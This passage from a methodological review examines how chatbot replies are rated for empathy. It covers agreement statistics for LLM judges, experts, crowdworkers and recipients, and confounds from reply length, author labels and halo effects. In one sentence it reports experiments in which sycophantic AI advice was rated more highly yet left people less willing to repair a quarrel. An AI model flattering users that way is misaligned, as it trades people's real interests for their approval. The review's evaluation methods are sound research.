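where $TP$ counts the replies that both the judge and the experts marked yes, $FP$ those that only the judge marked yes, and $FN$ those that only the experts did. To use it on a scale from 0 to 2, a researcher has to decide where "yes" begins. In the invented table, treat Expert 1 as correct. If any exploration counts as a yes, both experts say yes to 50 replies and disagree on 20, so F1 is 0.83. If only strong exploration counts, both say yes to 10 and disagree on 20, and F1 is 0.50. Nobody has changed a single mark.

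The swings are larger in real data. Kumar and colleagues compared expert and crowd ratings of how accepted a reply would make someone feel, on a scale from 1 to 7. F1, out of 100, ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the cut-off. Without a cut-off, F1 treats a 6 in place of a 7 as just as wrong as a 1, and the score was 16.4.

F1 also tends to fall as a scale gets longer, because raters have more wrong marks to choose from. It can therefore favour a shorter scale even when raters agree better on a longer one. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 on EPITOME, which has three marks, and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, which has seven. But their agreement, measured by mean kappa, was higher on Perceived Empathy (0.60) than on EPITOME (0.46).

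### Experts, crowdworkers and models on the same conversations

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four datasets and had them rated on the 21 items of the four scales compared earlier. In three of the datasets, they sampled from the top, middle and bottom of the crowd's scores to include poor replies as well as good ones. Three of the study's authors served as experts. Two were senior communications professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each expert made 1,050 judgements. Crowdworkers made 2,844, and three language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 3,150 in total.

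The median weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58, with a range from 0.11 to 0.84 across items and pairs. Between Gemini and the median of the three experts' marks, it was 0.60. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model approaches expert reliability, which is fair, but 0.60 against 0.58 makes it look slightly better than an expert, and the two figures are not quite comparable. A median of three experts contains less random error than one expert's marks, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose a fourth expert were exactly as good as the others, with independent errors and no difference in generosity. If experts agree with each other at $r=0.58$, the fourth would agree with the average of the three at

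$$\frac{2r}{1+(1+2r)/3}=\frac{1.16}{1.72}\approx 0.67$$

Agreement with their median should be slightly lower, so Gemini seems a little worse than a fourth expert would be.

The choice of model also matters. With prompts that included worked examples, the median across the 21 items in the preprint's supplement works out at 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. Gemini's figure may be lower there because the supplement appears to compare Gemini with individual experts before taking a median.

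The models also had more help than the crowdworkers. Their prompt contained several pages on empathic communication, including warnings against unsolicited advice and closed questions, followed by three examples with the experts' scores. The models' agreement with the experts therefore shows that they can apply the experts' marking scheme, which is useful for scoring thousands of replies consistently, but it is not independent evidence that the scheme is right.

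Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less. The preprint gives a median kappa of 0.33 in its results but 0.20 in its discussion. The kappas it lists for individual items have a median of 0.33, so 0.20 is probably outdated or a mistake. The crowd gave higher average marks than the experts on 18 of the 21 items. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

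Kumar and colleagues argue that training crowdworkers would not close the gap, since the EPITOME crowdworkers had up to an hour of training and still fell short. But in their figures, the crowdworkers did clearly worse than the experts only on explorations, where they agreed with the experts' median at 0.51, while the experts' median agreement with each other was 0.76. The crowdworkers' figure was the higher one on emotional reactions (0.70 against 0.53) and interpretations (0.37 against 0.29). An hour of training may therefore be worth paying for, although comparing crowdworkers with a median inflates their agreement, as it does the model's, and EPITOME differs from the other scales in more than training.

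Averaging several crowdworkers' scores did not bring them up to the experts' standard, which is to be expected if crowdworkers share a tendency to score generously.

### Which items raters agree on

Agreement varies more from item to item than between experts and models. The table gives weighted kappas from Kumar and colleagues. The first column of figures shows the median kappa across the three pairs of experts, and the others show how well Gemini and the crowd agree with the experts' median mark.

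| Item | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
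| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The two lowest expert figures in the table are both for showing understanding, on different scales. The model tended to agree less with the experts on items where the experts agreed less with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 across items. For the crowd, the correlation was only 0.17. Matthew Groh, who led the work with Kumar, said in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that LLM judges are "only as reliable as the framework is."

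The item on dismissing emotions is an exception. Experts agreed on it moderately well, but Gemini barely agreed with them, and in the supplement none of the three models scored above 0.14 with either style of prompt. A high average across a scale can hide such low agreement on one item. A developer who used these models to look for replies that dismiss someone's distress would probably miss many that an expert would catch, or flag many that an expert would not.

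Gemini matched or exceeded the experts' median of 0.58 on 15 of the 21 items. Seven of those 15 items are from Perceived Empathy, whose items overlap, so the 15 results are not all independent evidence.

Researchers also can't assume that an item found reliable in someone else's study will be reliable in their own setting. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) measured agreement between a model and trained lay annotators on psychotherapy transcripts, using the intraclass correlation, which, like kappa, has a maximum of 1. Agreement was high again for exploration (0.732), but it was highest for interpretation (0.749) and lowest for emotional reactions (0.601). Therapists may signal understanding more explicitly than strangers on Reddit, or the annotators may have had clearer instructions.

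The experts might also have agreed more with better preparation. They read a short overview of the scales and then worked alone, whereas communication researchers usually train coders over several rounds until their scores converge. Trained annotators using Verbal Person Centeredness, another scheme for comforting messages, have reached an alpha of 0.73 on 15-minute conversations. Low agreement may mean that an item was poorly explained, rather than that the quality is too subjective to measure.

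### When recipients disagree with experts

Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) reports that models judge empathy almost as well as experts and "much better" than non-experts. This conclusion holds only if the experts' ratings are the right standard, and one of the four datasets gives a reason to doubt that they are.

The people in the Perceived Empathy dataset had recorded an account of a complicated personal situation, received a written reply, and said how the reply made them feel. Researchers could therefore compare outsiders' ratings with the recipients' own on the six items that ask how a reply would make someone feel. The recipients did not rate the other three items. On the six, the crowd matched the recipients better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11.

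Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd's advantage isn't real. Recipients mostly gave marks of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because it feels rude to mark down a stranger who tried to help. Crowdworkers also give high marks, so their scores will be close to the recipients' even if the two groups disagree about which replies are better.

The arithmetic of weighted kappa makes this explanation plausible. For two sets of marks $x$ and $y$, the earlier formula is equivalent to

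$$\kappa_w=\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{var}(x)+\mathrm{var}(y)+(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

where the variances measure how spread out each set of marks is, the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. A difference in average marks makes the denominator larger and kappa smaller. Suppose experts put the replies in exactly the same order as the recipients but always mark two points lower, and both sets of marks have a variance of 1. Kappa is 2/(1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33. Now suppose crowdworkers have the same average and variance as the recipients, but their marks correlate with the recipients' at only 0.4. Kappa is 0.8/2, or 0.40. The crowd gets the higher kappa although the experts know far better which replies worked. A rank correlation ignores generosity and would help to decide between the explanations, but the comparison with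 recipients uses kappa.

The other possibility is that experts measure something that recipients do not feel. An expert may mark a reply down for a closed question or a piece of advice, while the person who received it noticed mainly that somebody had bothered to write. In their later study of people practising empathy with a chatbot, Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients judge generously, and that detecting an intention to comfort may be enough to make them feel heard. If so, the high marks are not simply politeness, and the replies may have worked, including some that the experts thought clumsy.

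The six items are worded as requests for an outsider's prediction, which supports this reading. The recipient's own answer, polite or not, is the most direct evidence of whether that prediction was right. This argument does not apply to items about behaviour, such as whether a supporter asked a question, because these are facts about the text and the recipient has no special authority over them.

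Outside raters may be unable to detect some of what recipients report, because it isn't in the text. The effect of choosing an AI partner in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* suggests this. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, ratings of all three kinds of empathy depended more on the rater than on the text, and people who were optimistic about AI gave higher ratings. Those raters were outsiders judging texts, and recipients' ratings presumably depend even more on the person giving them.

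In the garlic case, Reply B, the warm correction, loses marks on Lend an Ear for its advice. But the worried son or daughter might feel either well looked after or contradicted, and agreement between experts wouldn't show which.

Both explanations could be partly true, but even the crowd's 0.33 is low, and none of these outsiders predicted recipients' feelings well. Until someone does, a score from experts, or from an LLM judge that imitates them, is best read as a measure of how closely a reply follows professional advice on empathic communication.

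### Model rankings and people's choices

The March 2026 study by Kumar and colleagues gave people a simpler task than rating on a seven-point scale. The researchers showed 150 people ten pairs of conversations each and asked which conversation in each pair would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard. The judge model, GPT-4o, scored each conversation from −12 to 12 by adding its marks for Lend an Ear's three merits and subtracting its marks for the three faults. The human ranking, based on the 1,500 choices, correlated at 0.85 with the model's pairwise ranking.

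These were untrained crowdworkers, much like the ones who had agreed poorly with experts. Choosing between two conversations probably suited them better than scoring each one, because a generous rater who would give both a 6 still has to pick one, so their generosity doesn't affect the result. The selection of conversations also helped, because the researchers took three from every tenth of the ranking in each of five scenarios, which guaranteed a wide range of quality. A developer comparing two good chatbots would face a much narrower range, so the correlation would probably be lower.

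When two conversations were one point apart, people picked the higher-scoring one 51% of the time, which is about chance. They picked it 73% of the time when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten. A one-point improvement in a model's score is therefore not evidence that people would notice the difference.

The study's main result, that coaching people with feedback from a model raised their scores by 2.9 points on average, falls inside this uncertain range. Kumar and colleagues say that an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time. But the curve they fitted to people's choices predicts 51% for a one-point difference and 65% for a five-point difference, which implies about 58% for 2.9 points.

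GPT-4o also played the person in trouble, coached the participants and scored the results. Participants who learned to follow its coaching were therefore scored by the same model, using the same list of good and bad behaviours. The human choices are valuable because they don't come from GPT-4o, but the people making them were onlookers. No real person received any of the support, so the 0.85 does not resolve the disagreement between experts and recipients.

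### Other errors of LLM judges

A judge can agree well with experts on average and still make systematic errors. Reply length is the most familiar cause. Kumar and colleagues list other known weaknesses of models as annotators, including variation between runs, inconsistency across contexts, misplaced confidence and human-like biases.

An order effect occurs when a judge comparing two replies favours the one shown first or the one shown last. Researchers can measure it by running every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs this way, making 200 decisions, and picks the reply shown first 120 times. Each pair in which the judge picks the same reply both times adds exactly one win for the first position, so a consistent judge would have picked the first reply 100 times. The 20 extra wins mean that in at least 20 pairs the judge switched replies to stay with the first position.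 A sensible rule is to count such pairs as ties. Randomising the order needs only one decision per pair and stops the bias from favouring one model, but it leaves the errors in the data as noise.

Self-preference is harder to measure. If GPT-4o favors its own replies, it may be biased, or the replies may be better. Researchers can tell by having people judge the same pairs. If people choose GPT-4o's replies 60% of the time and GPT-4o chooses them 70% of the time, the extra 10 percentage points are a better estimate of self-preference than the 70%. Other models can replace the people, but models trained on similar text may share the same preferences.

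The simplest precaution is to have replies marked by a different model from the one that wrote them. In EQ-Bench's sample run, a model marked its own work. In *What Users Cannot See*, GPT-5.6 wrote the replies, and two models from other companies, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, marked them independently. The researchers averaged the two sets of marks and then checked them against clinically trained annotators. Both judges agreed substantially with the annotators. Averaging reduces the effect of each judge's individual biases, but only the check against people could reveal a bias that both judges share.

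A judge might also favour a familiar style whoever wrote it. In the 2026 practice study, Kumar and colleagues measured how different each participant's messages were from the most similar ones by other participants, with 0 meaning that the software detected no difference in meaning. The average was about 0.44 for randomly chosen conversations, between 0.35 and 0.38 for those in the top tenth, and between 0.18 and 0.20 for conversations in which language models played the supporter. The top human conversations were therefore more alike than the rest, but much less alike than the models'. Kumar and colleagues argue that comforting people depends on conventional phrases, which may well be true, but a judge that marked down unusual wording would produce the same pattern.

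Variation between runs seems the easiest error to remove. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Kumar and colleagues set it to zero so that the judge's marks would be consistent. This makes a judge more repeatable but no more accurate, and its marks remain just as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Switching from a prompt with examples to one with instructions to reason step by step lowered GPT-4o's agreement with experts from 0.39 to 0.13 on demonstrating understanding and from 0.88 to 0.64 on explorations. The same switch raised Gemini's agreement from 0.57 to 0.61 and from 0.80 to 0.89. A reliability result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and a developer who changes either has to test the judge again.

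### Whether higher scores lead to better outcomes

Recipients can say how a reply makes them feel within a minute of reading it, but their answer does not show whether the reply helps them sleep, take their tablets or go back to the doctor. Very little evidence connects empathy scores with these outcomes.

Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026), in *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, discuss a systematic review of language models in communication between doctors and patients. Across 10 studies, raters found the models' replies more empathetic than the doctors' by about one standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). Mishuris and colleagues point out that trust and safety, the outcomes that matter most in deciding whether to use these tools widely, are still unknown. They ask for trials in ordinary care that measure both alongside perceived empathy.

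Some trials show that people feel better after using a chatbot. *What Users Cannot See* cites a two-week randomised trial from 2017 in which Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, reduced self-reported symptoms of depression. Kumar and colleagues cite a more recent trial of a language model designed for therapy, after which people reported less anxiety and depression. Both trials tested whole treatments, so they don't show that replies with higher empathy scores did more good. The benefit might have come from the exercises or from having something to do every day.

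A correlation between scores and outcomes wouldn't show that empathy helps either, because people with milder troubles might both rate a chatbot more highly and recover sooner, even if empathy made no difference. A convincing study would randomly assign people to replies that give the same advice with more or less empathic wording, score the replies, and ask weeks later how the recipients were and what they had done. It would also need many participants, because any effect from the wording of a few messages is probably small compared with everything else in a person's life. The closest evidence so far comes from experiments on sycophantic advice, in which the replies that people rated more highly left them less willing to repair a quarrel.

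### A procedure for testing raters

The following steps put the evidence together for a developer or clinic that wants to use an LLM judge.

1. Collect conversations from the setting where the judge will work, and make sure that they include poor replies. With 50 conversations per scale, as in the 2025 study, the kappa for a single item is still uncertain, so report a confidence interval. One way to get it is to recalculate kappa on many random resamples of the conversations.
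2. Ask at least three experts to mark every conversation independently. At least one of them should have had no part in writing the scale. Calculate weighted kappa for each pair of experts on each item, and look at the table of marks as well, in case nearly everything has the same mark.
3. For each weak item, read the conversations on which the experts disagreed, rewrite the instructions and try again with new conversations. Drop the item if agreement stays low. This has a cost, because the items on showing understanding are among the weakest and are also close to the heart of empathic communication. A scale without them may mostly reward asking questions and withholding advice, and it should then have a more modest name than "empathy".
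4. Choose a judge that did not write any of the replies, fix its prompt, and compare it with the experts on each remaining item. To make the comparison fair, take the experts one at a time: leave one out, and see whether the judge agrees with the others as well as that expert does. Leave any item that the judge fails to human raters, however good its average. If the judge compares pairs, run them in both orders.
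5. Give some of the replies to real recipients and ask how the replies made them feel. Compare their answers with the judge's scores using a rank correlation as well as kappa, so that polite marking doesn't hide agreement or create it. Where the recipients and the experts part ways, report both scores instead of averaging them. If possible, contact the recipients again after a few weeks.
6. Repeat the fourth step whenever the judge or its prompt changes, and the fifth when the chatbot starts to serve a different group of people.

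## Separating empathy from length, format and the author's label

### Comparisons between chatbots and clinicians

Raters often score chatbots' replies higher for empathy than clinicians' replies. But the replies usually also differ in length and layout, and raters may react to who they think wrote them.

The best-known early comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), used 195 medical questions from Reddit's AskDocs forum, where verified doctors volunteer answers. It compared the doctors' replies with those of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals judged each pair of replies without knowing who had written them. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of judgements. On average, they rated 45.1% of its replies empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors'.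 The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, so a rater who had seen a few pairs could probably guess who had written each reply.

One question came from someone who had splashed bleach in an eye. The doctor replied in a few short sentences that it sounded fine, that the eye needed flushing and that Poison Control could help. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear about the accident, then explained how to rinse the eye, for how long, and when to get help. The chatbot's reply scored 4.67 for empathy and the doctor's scored 2.33. The chatbot's reply expresses more sympathy, but it is also longer and more detailed, so sympathy alone may not explain the difference in scores.

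Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies of this kind from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the humans; the other two were both in dermatology. Howcroft and colleagues then pooled 13 studies, all of ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, and found a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in the chatbots' favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This measure divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores, which lets researchers combine studies that used different scales. At 0.87, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

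The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, from 2.08 in favour of ChatGPT to 0.99 in favour of clinicians. The difference in the study by Ayers and colleagues was 1.91, one of the largest. Clinicians answered their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. One favoured ChatGPT by 0.48, and the other favoured clinicians by 0.99. Two studies are too few to establish it, but volunteers on a forum may be unusually easy to beat.

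Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, mostly a single question. The other used the CARE Measure and found a difference of 0.15, the smallest of those in ChatGPT's favour. In every study, outsiders rated the replies in place of the patients who had asked the questions. Public accounts of the result can omit these details. In *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (2025), Howick, who co-wrote the review, writes that the raters used "validated assessment tools".

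Mishuris and colleagues discuss a pooled difference of about one standard deviation, which appears to come from Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. Only four of the studies in that review contributed to the figure. The two reviews share some studies, including the one by Ayers and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm each other.

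### The effect of the author's label

Most of these studies hid the author from the raters, whereas people who use a chatbot generally know that it is one. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested the effects of the text and the label separately. They took 65 of the questions that Ayers and colleagues used, with both replies to each. Every participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants that a doctor had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who wrote it.

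The researchers recruited 2,484 people and analysed the ratings of 1,454. The rest had failed an attention check, misidentified the stated author or summarised the patient's question wrongly. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the four averages in each row.

| Rating | Chatbot's text, chatbot label | Doctor's text, chatbot label | Doctor's text, doctor label | Chatbot's text, doctor label | Gain from chatbot's text | Gain from doctor label |
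|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.30 | 2.33 | 2.58 | 3.65 | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Quality | 3.94 | 3.10 | 3.22 | 4.19 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Liking | 3.45 | 2.60 | 2.79 | 3.86 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Trust | 3.58 | 2.76 | 3.12 | 3.94 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Goodness | 3.66 | 2.78 | 2.95 | 4.05 | 0.99 | 0.28 |

The text affected empathy scores more than three times as much as the label did. The chatbot's text scored about a point higher than the doctor's, whoever participants believed had written it, and a doctor label added about 0.3 points to either text. When both texts were labelled correctly, the chatbot's scored 3.30 and the doctor's 2.58, a difference of 0.72 points. This is the most relevant figure for a clinic that tells patients when a chatbot is answering.

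The label effect is less certain than the text effect. The analysis included 978 people with a doctor label but only 476 with a chatbot label. If the groups started out equal in size, the checks removed many more people from the chatbot-label groups, and those who remained may have felt differently about AI from those who were removed. Within each label, nearly equal numbers of people read each kind of text, so this problem affects the comparison between texts less.

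Labels also affect the people who receive the replies. In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), described by Ruben and colleagues, recipients who did not know the author felt more heard after a chatbot's reply than after a human's. They felt less heard when they learned that a chatbot had written the reply than when they learned that a person had. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* appears to describe the same experiment, and reports that people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the labels were accurate. The label therefore cancelled the text's advantage, whereas in the study by Ruben and colleagues it removed only part of it. One possible reason is that the forum doctors in that study wrote such short replies that the chatbot started with a larger advantage.

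*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes another experiment, in which AI wrote all the replies and the researchers assigned the author labels at random. Participants found replies with a human label more empathetic, and this difference can't be due to the wording. Among people who saw a human label, those who suspected more AI editing gave lower ratings. Suspicion may have lowered their ratings, but people who disliked a reply may also have been more likely to suspect AI editing.

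Raters aren't necessarily making a mistake when the author's label affects their scores. If feeling cared for depends partly on believing that someone took the trouble to write, the label changes the recipient's real experience. The effect distorts the scores only when a researcher wants to measure the wording alone.

### General approval

All five ratings in the study by Ruben and colleagues rose and fell together. The chatbot's text gained 1.02 points for empathy and 0.99 for how good the reply was. If participants had been judging empathy separately, the empathy gain should have stood out. Psychologists call this kind of spillover a halo effect, where a person's general impression, good or bad, affects their answers to more specific questions.

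A halo effect may have caused this pattern, but the chatbot's replies also contained more medical information, so they may really have been better on several counts. Participants also rated all five qualities after reading a single reply, which may have encouraged them to give similar marks for each. Whatever the cause, the scores don't show that the chatbot is better at empathy in particular.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) reports similar evidence. Assessors judged replies to health questions on Reddit in ten areas, and rated doctors' replies more negatively than AI replies in every area except the use of references. But when the researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5, they found significant differences in references and empathy. Assessors may find it easier to judge empathy separately when neither reply is obviously worse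 overall.

Some raters can clearly separate empathy from quality. In one exchange from the study by Ayers and colleagues, a person who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The doctor's reply was just a list of danger signs. It scored higher than the chatbot's reply for quality (4.67 to 4.33) but much lower for empathy (2.33 to 4.67). All three raters still preferred the chatbot's reply.

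### Length and format

To find out how the replies differed, Ruben and colleagues had 11 trained students code 13 features of the text. The students did not know who had written the replies or that AI was involved. The largest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed. Doctors' replies averaged 2.42 out of 3 and the chatbot's 1.11, a gap of 1.82 standard deviations. The chatbot also did much better on active listening (1.57), collaborative language (1.56), encouraging follow-up (1.44) and clear structure (1.38), and it included more biomedical information (1.28).

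The differences were smaller for features closer to empathy, such as validating emotions (0.79), bringing in emotional or social matters (0.78) and reassurance (0.44). The chatbot also used more non-judgemental language (0.84) and more praise for seeking help (0.66). It used slightly less directive language and did not differ in jargon. A 20-word reply will nearly always seem rushed, so some of the largest differences may have come mainly from length.

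A group of relationship features, including validation and reassurance, predicted higher empathy ratings for both kinds of reply, so participants did respond partly to empathy. But a second group, clear structure and encouraging follow-up, also predicted higher ratings for doctors' replies. A doctor might therefore get a higher empathy rating by setting out the next steps in order, without saying anything more about feelings.

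Chatbots write long replies unless told otherwise. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions from a paid medical website to two chatbots on their default settings. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 889 words per reply, GPT-4o 477 and the doctors 194. Coders classified the emotion in every sentence, and nearly all the replies were mainly neutral. Gemini's replies were much less likely than the doctors' to lack a third emotion, but they had far more sentences in which one could appear.

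Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, asked ChatGPT for full and brief replies to ten patient questions. Two medical students scored empathy. As Howcroft and colleagues report, the full replies scored significantly higher than the clinicians' replies, but the brief ones did not ($P=0.125$). This is weak evidence for the length explanation, because with only ten questions the study could easily have missed a real advantage for the brief replies. Comparing the full and brief replies directly would be a better test of length.

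A larger study suggests that chatbots keep an advantage over doctors when their replies are similar in length. *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (Chen, Parsa and colleagues, 2024) asked three models to answer each of 200 questions in about 125 words, the average length of the doctors' replies. Cancer specialists then rated the replies.

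| Author | Average words | Empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 125 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.62 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 0.74 and 0.85 points higher than the doctors with only slightly longer replies. Claude often exceeded the length limit, and its extra words may account for some of its lead over the other two models. However, only the average lengths were matched. The doctors' replies varied widely in length while the chatbots' stayed close to the limit, so many individual pairs still differed in length.

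*Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025) has the strongest apparent evidence that longer replies score higher. Thirty people rated replies by ChatGPT, Claude and health professionals to nine scenarios, and length accounted for about 48% of the variation in average compassion scores. But the chatbots wrote the longer replies, so anything else that people liked about the chatbots' replies would also make length look important. In one scenario, someone falls ill and a friend has to miss a trip. The human reply, which included "I was only going to please Jack," was only 37 characters shorter than the chatbots' average but scored 1.6 points lower.

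A more recent study found no clear chatbot advantage. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 15 questions from patients and families in invented end-of-life cases in intensive care. Experienced intensive care doctors, told to be clear and empathetic, wrote one set of replies. ChatGPT (GPT-5) wrote another, and different doctors revised ChatGPT drafts for a third. Doctors and nurses gave the doctors' replies and ChatGPT's unrevised replies the same median empathy score, 3.2. Lay raters gave the doctors' replies 3.0 and ChatGPT's 3.3, not a significant difference in the main analysis. In a second analysis, which used every rating instead of each rater's average, ChatGPT had a small but significant advantage of 0.22 points among lay raters.

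In this study the doctors wrote more than the chatbot, with a median of 336 Japanese characters against 234. Character count did not predict the ratings, and adjusting for it barely changed the results, so the study does not show that length explained the chatbots' advantage in other studies. The instructions may have mattered more, since forum volunteers have no particular reason to write with empathy. The study was also small, and its 45 raters did not agree closely.

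ChatGPT drafts revised by doctors scored highest, at 4.3 among doctors and nurses and 4.1 among lay raters. This doesn't show that starting from ChatGPT's draft raised the scores, because no doctor revised another doctor's draft for comparison.

### Matching lengths and adjusting for them

The simplest remedy is to match lengths question by question. A researcher can count the words in each clinician's reply, ask the chatbot for a reply of that length, and try again if the result is off by more than about 10%. Removing headings, bold type and bullet points from both replies eliminates differences in layout, although the order of the content will still differ. A 17-word limit would handicap any writer, so it is also worth asking clinicians to answer some questions at the chatbot's usual length.

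If the replies already exist, a researcher can use a regression with length as a covariate, meaning an extra variable that the analysis takes into account:

$$\text{score}_i=a+b\,\text{chatbot}_i+c\,\text{length}_i+e_i$$

Here $\text{chatbot}_i$ is 1 if a chatbot wrote reply $i$ and 0 if a clinician did, $a$ is a constant, $b$ is the chatbot's advantage at equal length, and $e_i$ is the part of the score the other terms don't explain. Suppose chatbot replies average 4.0 for empathy at 200 words and clinicians' replies average 3.0 at 100 words. Suppose also that, among replies by the same kind of author, each extra 100 words goes with 0.4 more points. The raw gap is 1.0 point, so the adjusted advantage is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 points.

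The slope of 0.4 must be estimated by comparing replies from the same kind of author. A regression on length alone, like the one that produced the 48% figure, would mix the effect of length with the effect of the author. In this example, a line fitted through the two group averages would make the full point look like an effect of length. A good analysis also allows for differences in how generous raters are and how difficult questions are, as the second analysis by Kokita and colleagues did.

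Regression adjusts poorly for length when the two groups' replies barely overlap in length. In the data from Ayers and colleagues, the middle half of the doctors' replies ran from 17 to 62 words, and the middle half of the chatbot's from 168 to 245. With few replies of equal length to compare, an adjusted result would depend heavily on the assumption that the effect of length follows a straight line. The tenth extra word may matter much more than the two-hundredth. Using the logarithm of length allows for this, but if the switch changes the result a lot, the data probably can't support either estimate.

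### Length-controlled win rates

When raters or an LLM judge choose between two replies, researchers can adjust the win rate in a similar way. AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking of chatbots, uses a more elaborate version of this method. The simple version adds a length term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\varphi d)}},\qquad \text{length-controlled win rate}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

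In this formula, $d$ is how much longer A's reply is than B's, in hundreds of words, $\varphi$ is the effect of that extra length, and $\theta$ is A's advantage at equal length. The researcher estimates $\varphi$ and $\theta$ from all the comparisons, then sets $d$ to zero to estimate how often A would win if the replies were equally long.

Suppose a judge compares chatbots A and B 1,000 times. In 900 comparisons, A's reply is 100 words longer and A wins 675 (75%). In the other 100, A's reply is 100 words shorter and A wins 50 (50%). A's raw win rate is 72.5%. To control for length, let $\theta$ be A's log-odds of winning when the replies are equally long, and $\varphi$ the amount that 100 extra words add to those log-odds. Then $\theta+\varphi=\log(0.75/0.25)=1.10$ and $\theta-\varphi=\log(0.5/0.5)=0$. Both $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are therefore 0.55, which gives A a length-controlled win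 rate of 63%.

A is still ahead, but by less. The estimate relies heavily on the 100 comparisons in which A's reply was shorter. If A had won 40 of those instead of 50, the controlled rate would fall to 59%, although the raw rate would drop by only one percentage point. Researchers can make the estimate less sensitive to a few results by collecting more pairs in which the chatbot that usually writes more gives the shorter reply.

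These adjustments apply to any score. Researchers need the same length checks when they train a model to sound warmer or use models to judge persuasion.

### Randomised labels and comparison items

Adjusting for length does not remove the effect of the author's label. To score the wording, researchers can hide the author and ask raters afterwards who they think wrote the reply. To measure the label's effect as well, they can assign labels at random, as Ruben and colleagues did. The label effect is the difference in scores between labels, averaged over human-written and model-written text. Because some labels will be false, researchers should tell participants afterwards who wrote each reply.

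It helps to keep everyone in at least one version of the analysis, including people who forgot or disbelieved the label. This preserves the balance that random assignment created, though it will probably make the label effect look smaller. Reporting how many people failed the checks in each group would also show whether one label led to more exclusions.

Researchers can check whether general approval is raising empathy scores by adding a rating that should not differ between replies. In the garlic example, they could lengthen Reply C, the curt correction, without making it warmer, then compare it with Reply B, the warm one. One group of raters would score both replies for empathy and another would score them for medical accuracy, which should be equal because the replies give the same medical advice. If B scores 1.5 points higher than C for empathy and 0.6 higher for accuracy, the 0.6 suggests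 that warm wording has improved raters' general opinion of the reply. The other 0.9 points are a rough estimate of the specific effect on empathy, because general approval may not raise both scores equally.

A researcher can also run the test in reverse, leaving the wording of B almost unchanged but adding a mistake that the user has no opinion about, such as a wrong figure for normal blood pressure. If raters who spot the mistake lower their empathy scores, those scores partly measure the quality of the information. A mistake that agreed with the user would add another confound, because people may also reward agreement.

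Trust is a poor comparison item because a reply that shows understanding may deserve more trust. Spelling or medical accuracy is better if the researcher has made sure that both replies are equal on it.

### When length is part of the quality

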